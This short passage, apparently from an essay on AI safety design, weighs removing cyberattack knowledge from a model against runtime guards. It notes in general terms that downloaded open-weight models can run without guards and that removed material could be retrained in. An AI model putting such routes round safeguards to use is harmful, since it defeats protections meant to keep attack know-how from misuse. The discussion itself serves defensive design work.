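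This layer should fail independently of guards in one respect, since no wording of a prompt can recover knowledge that the model lacks. It also stays in place when people download the model and run it without guards, as they could with Kimi K3.1 Pro from November 2026, although they could train the missing material back in. A guard inconveniences the honest users it wrongly flags, while a model with less knowledge of cyberattacks is less useful to every security researcher who relies on it.
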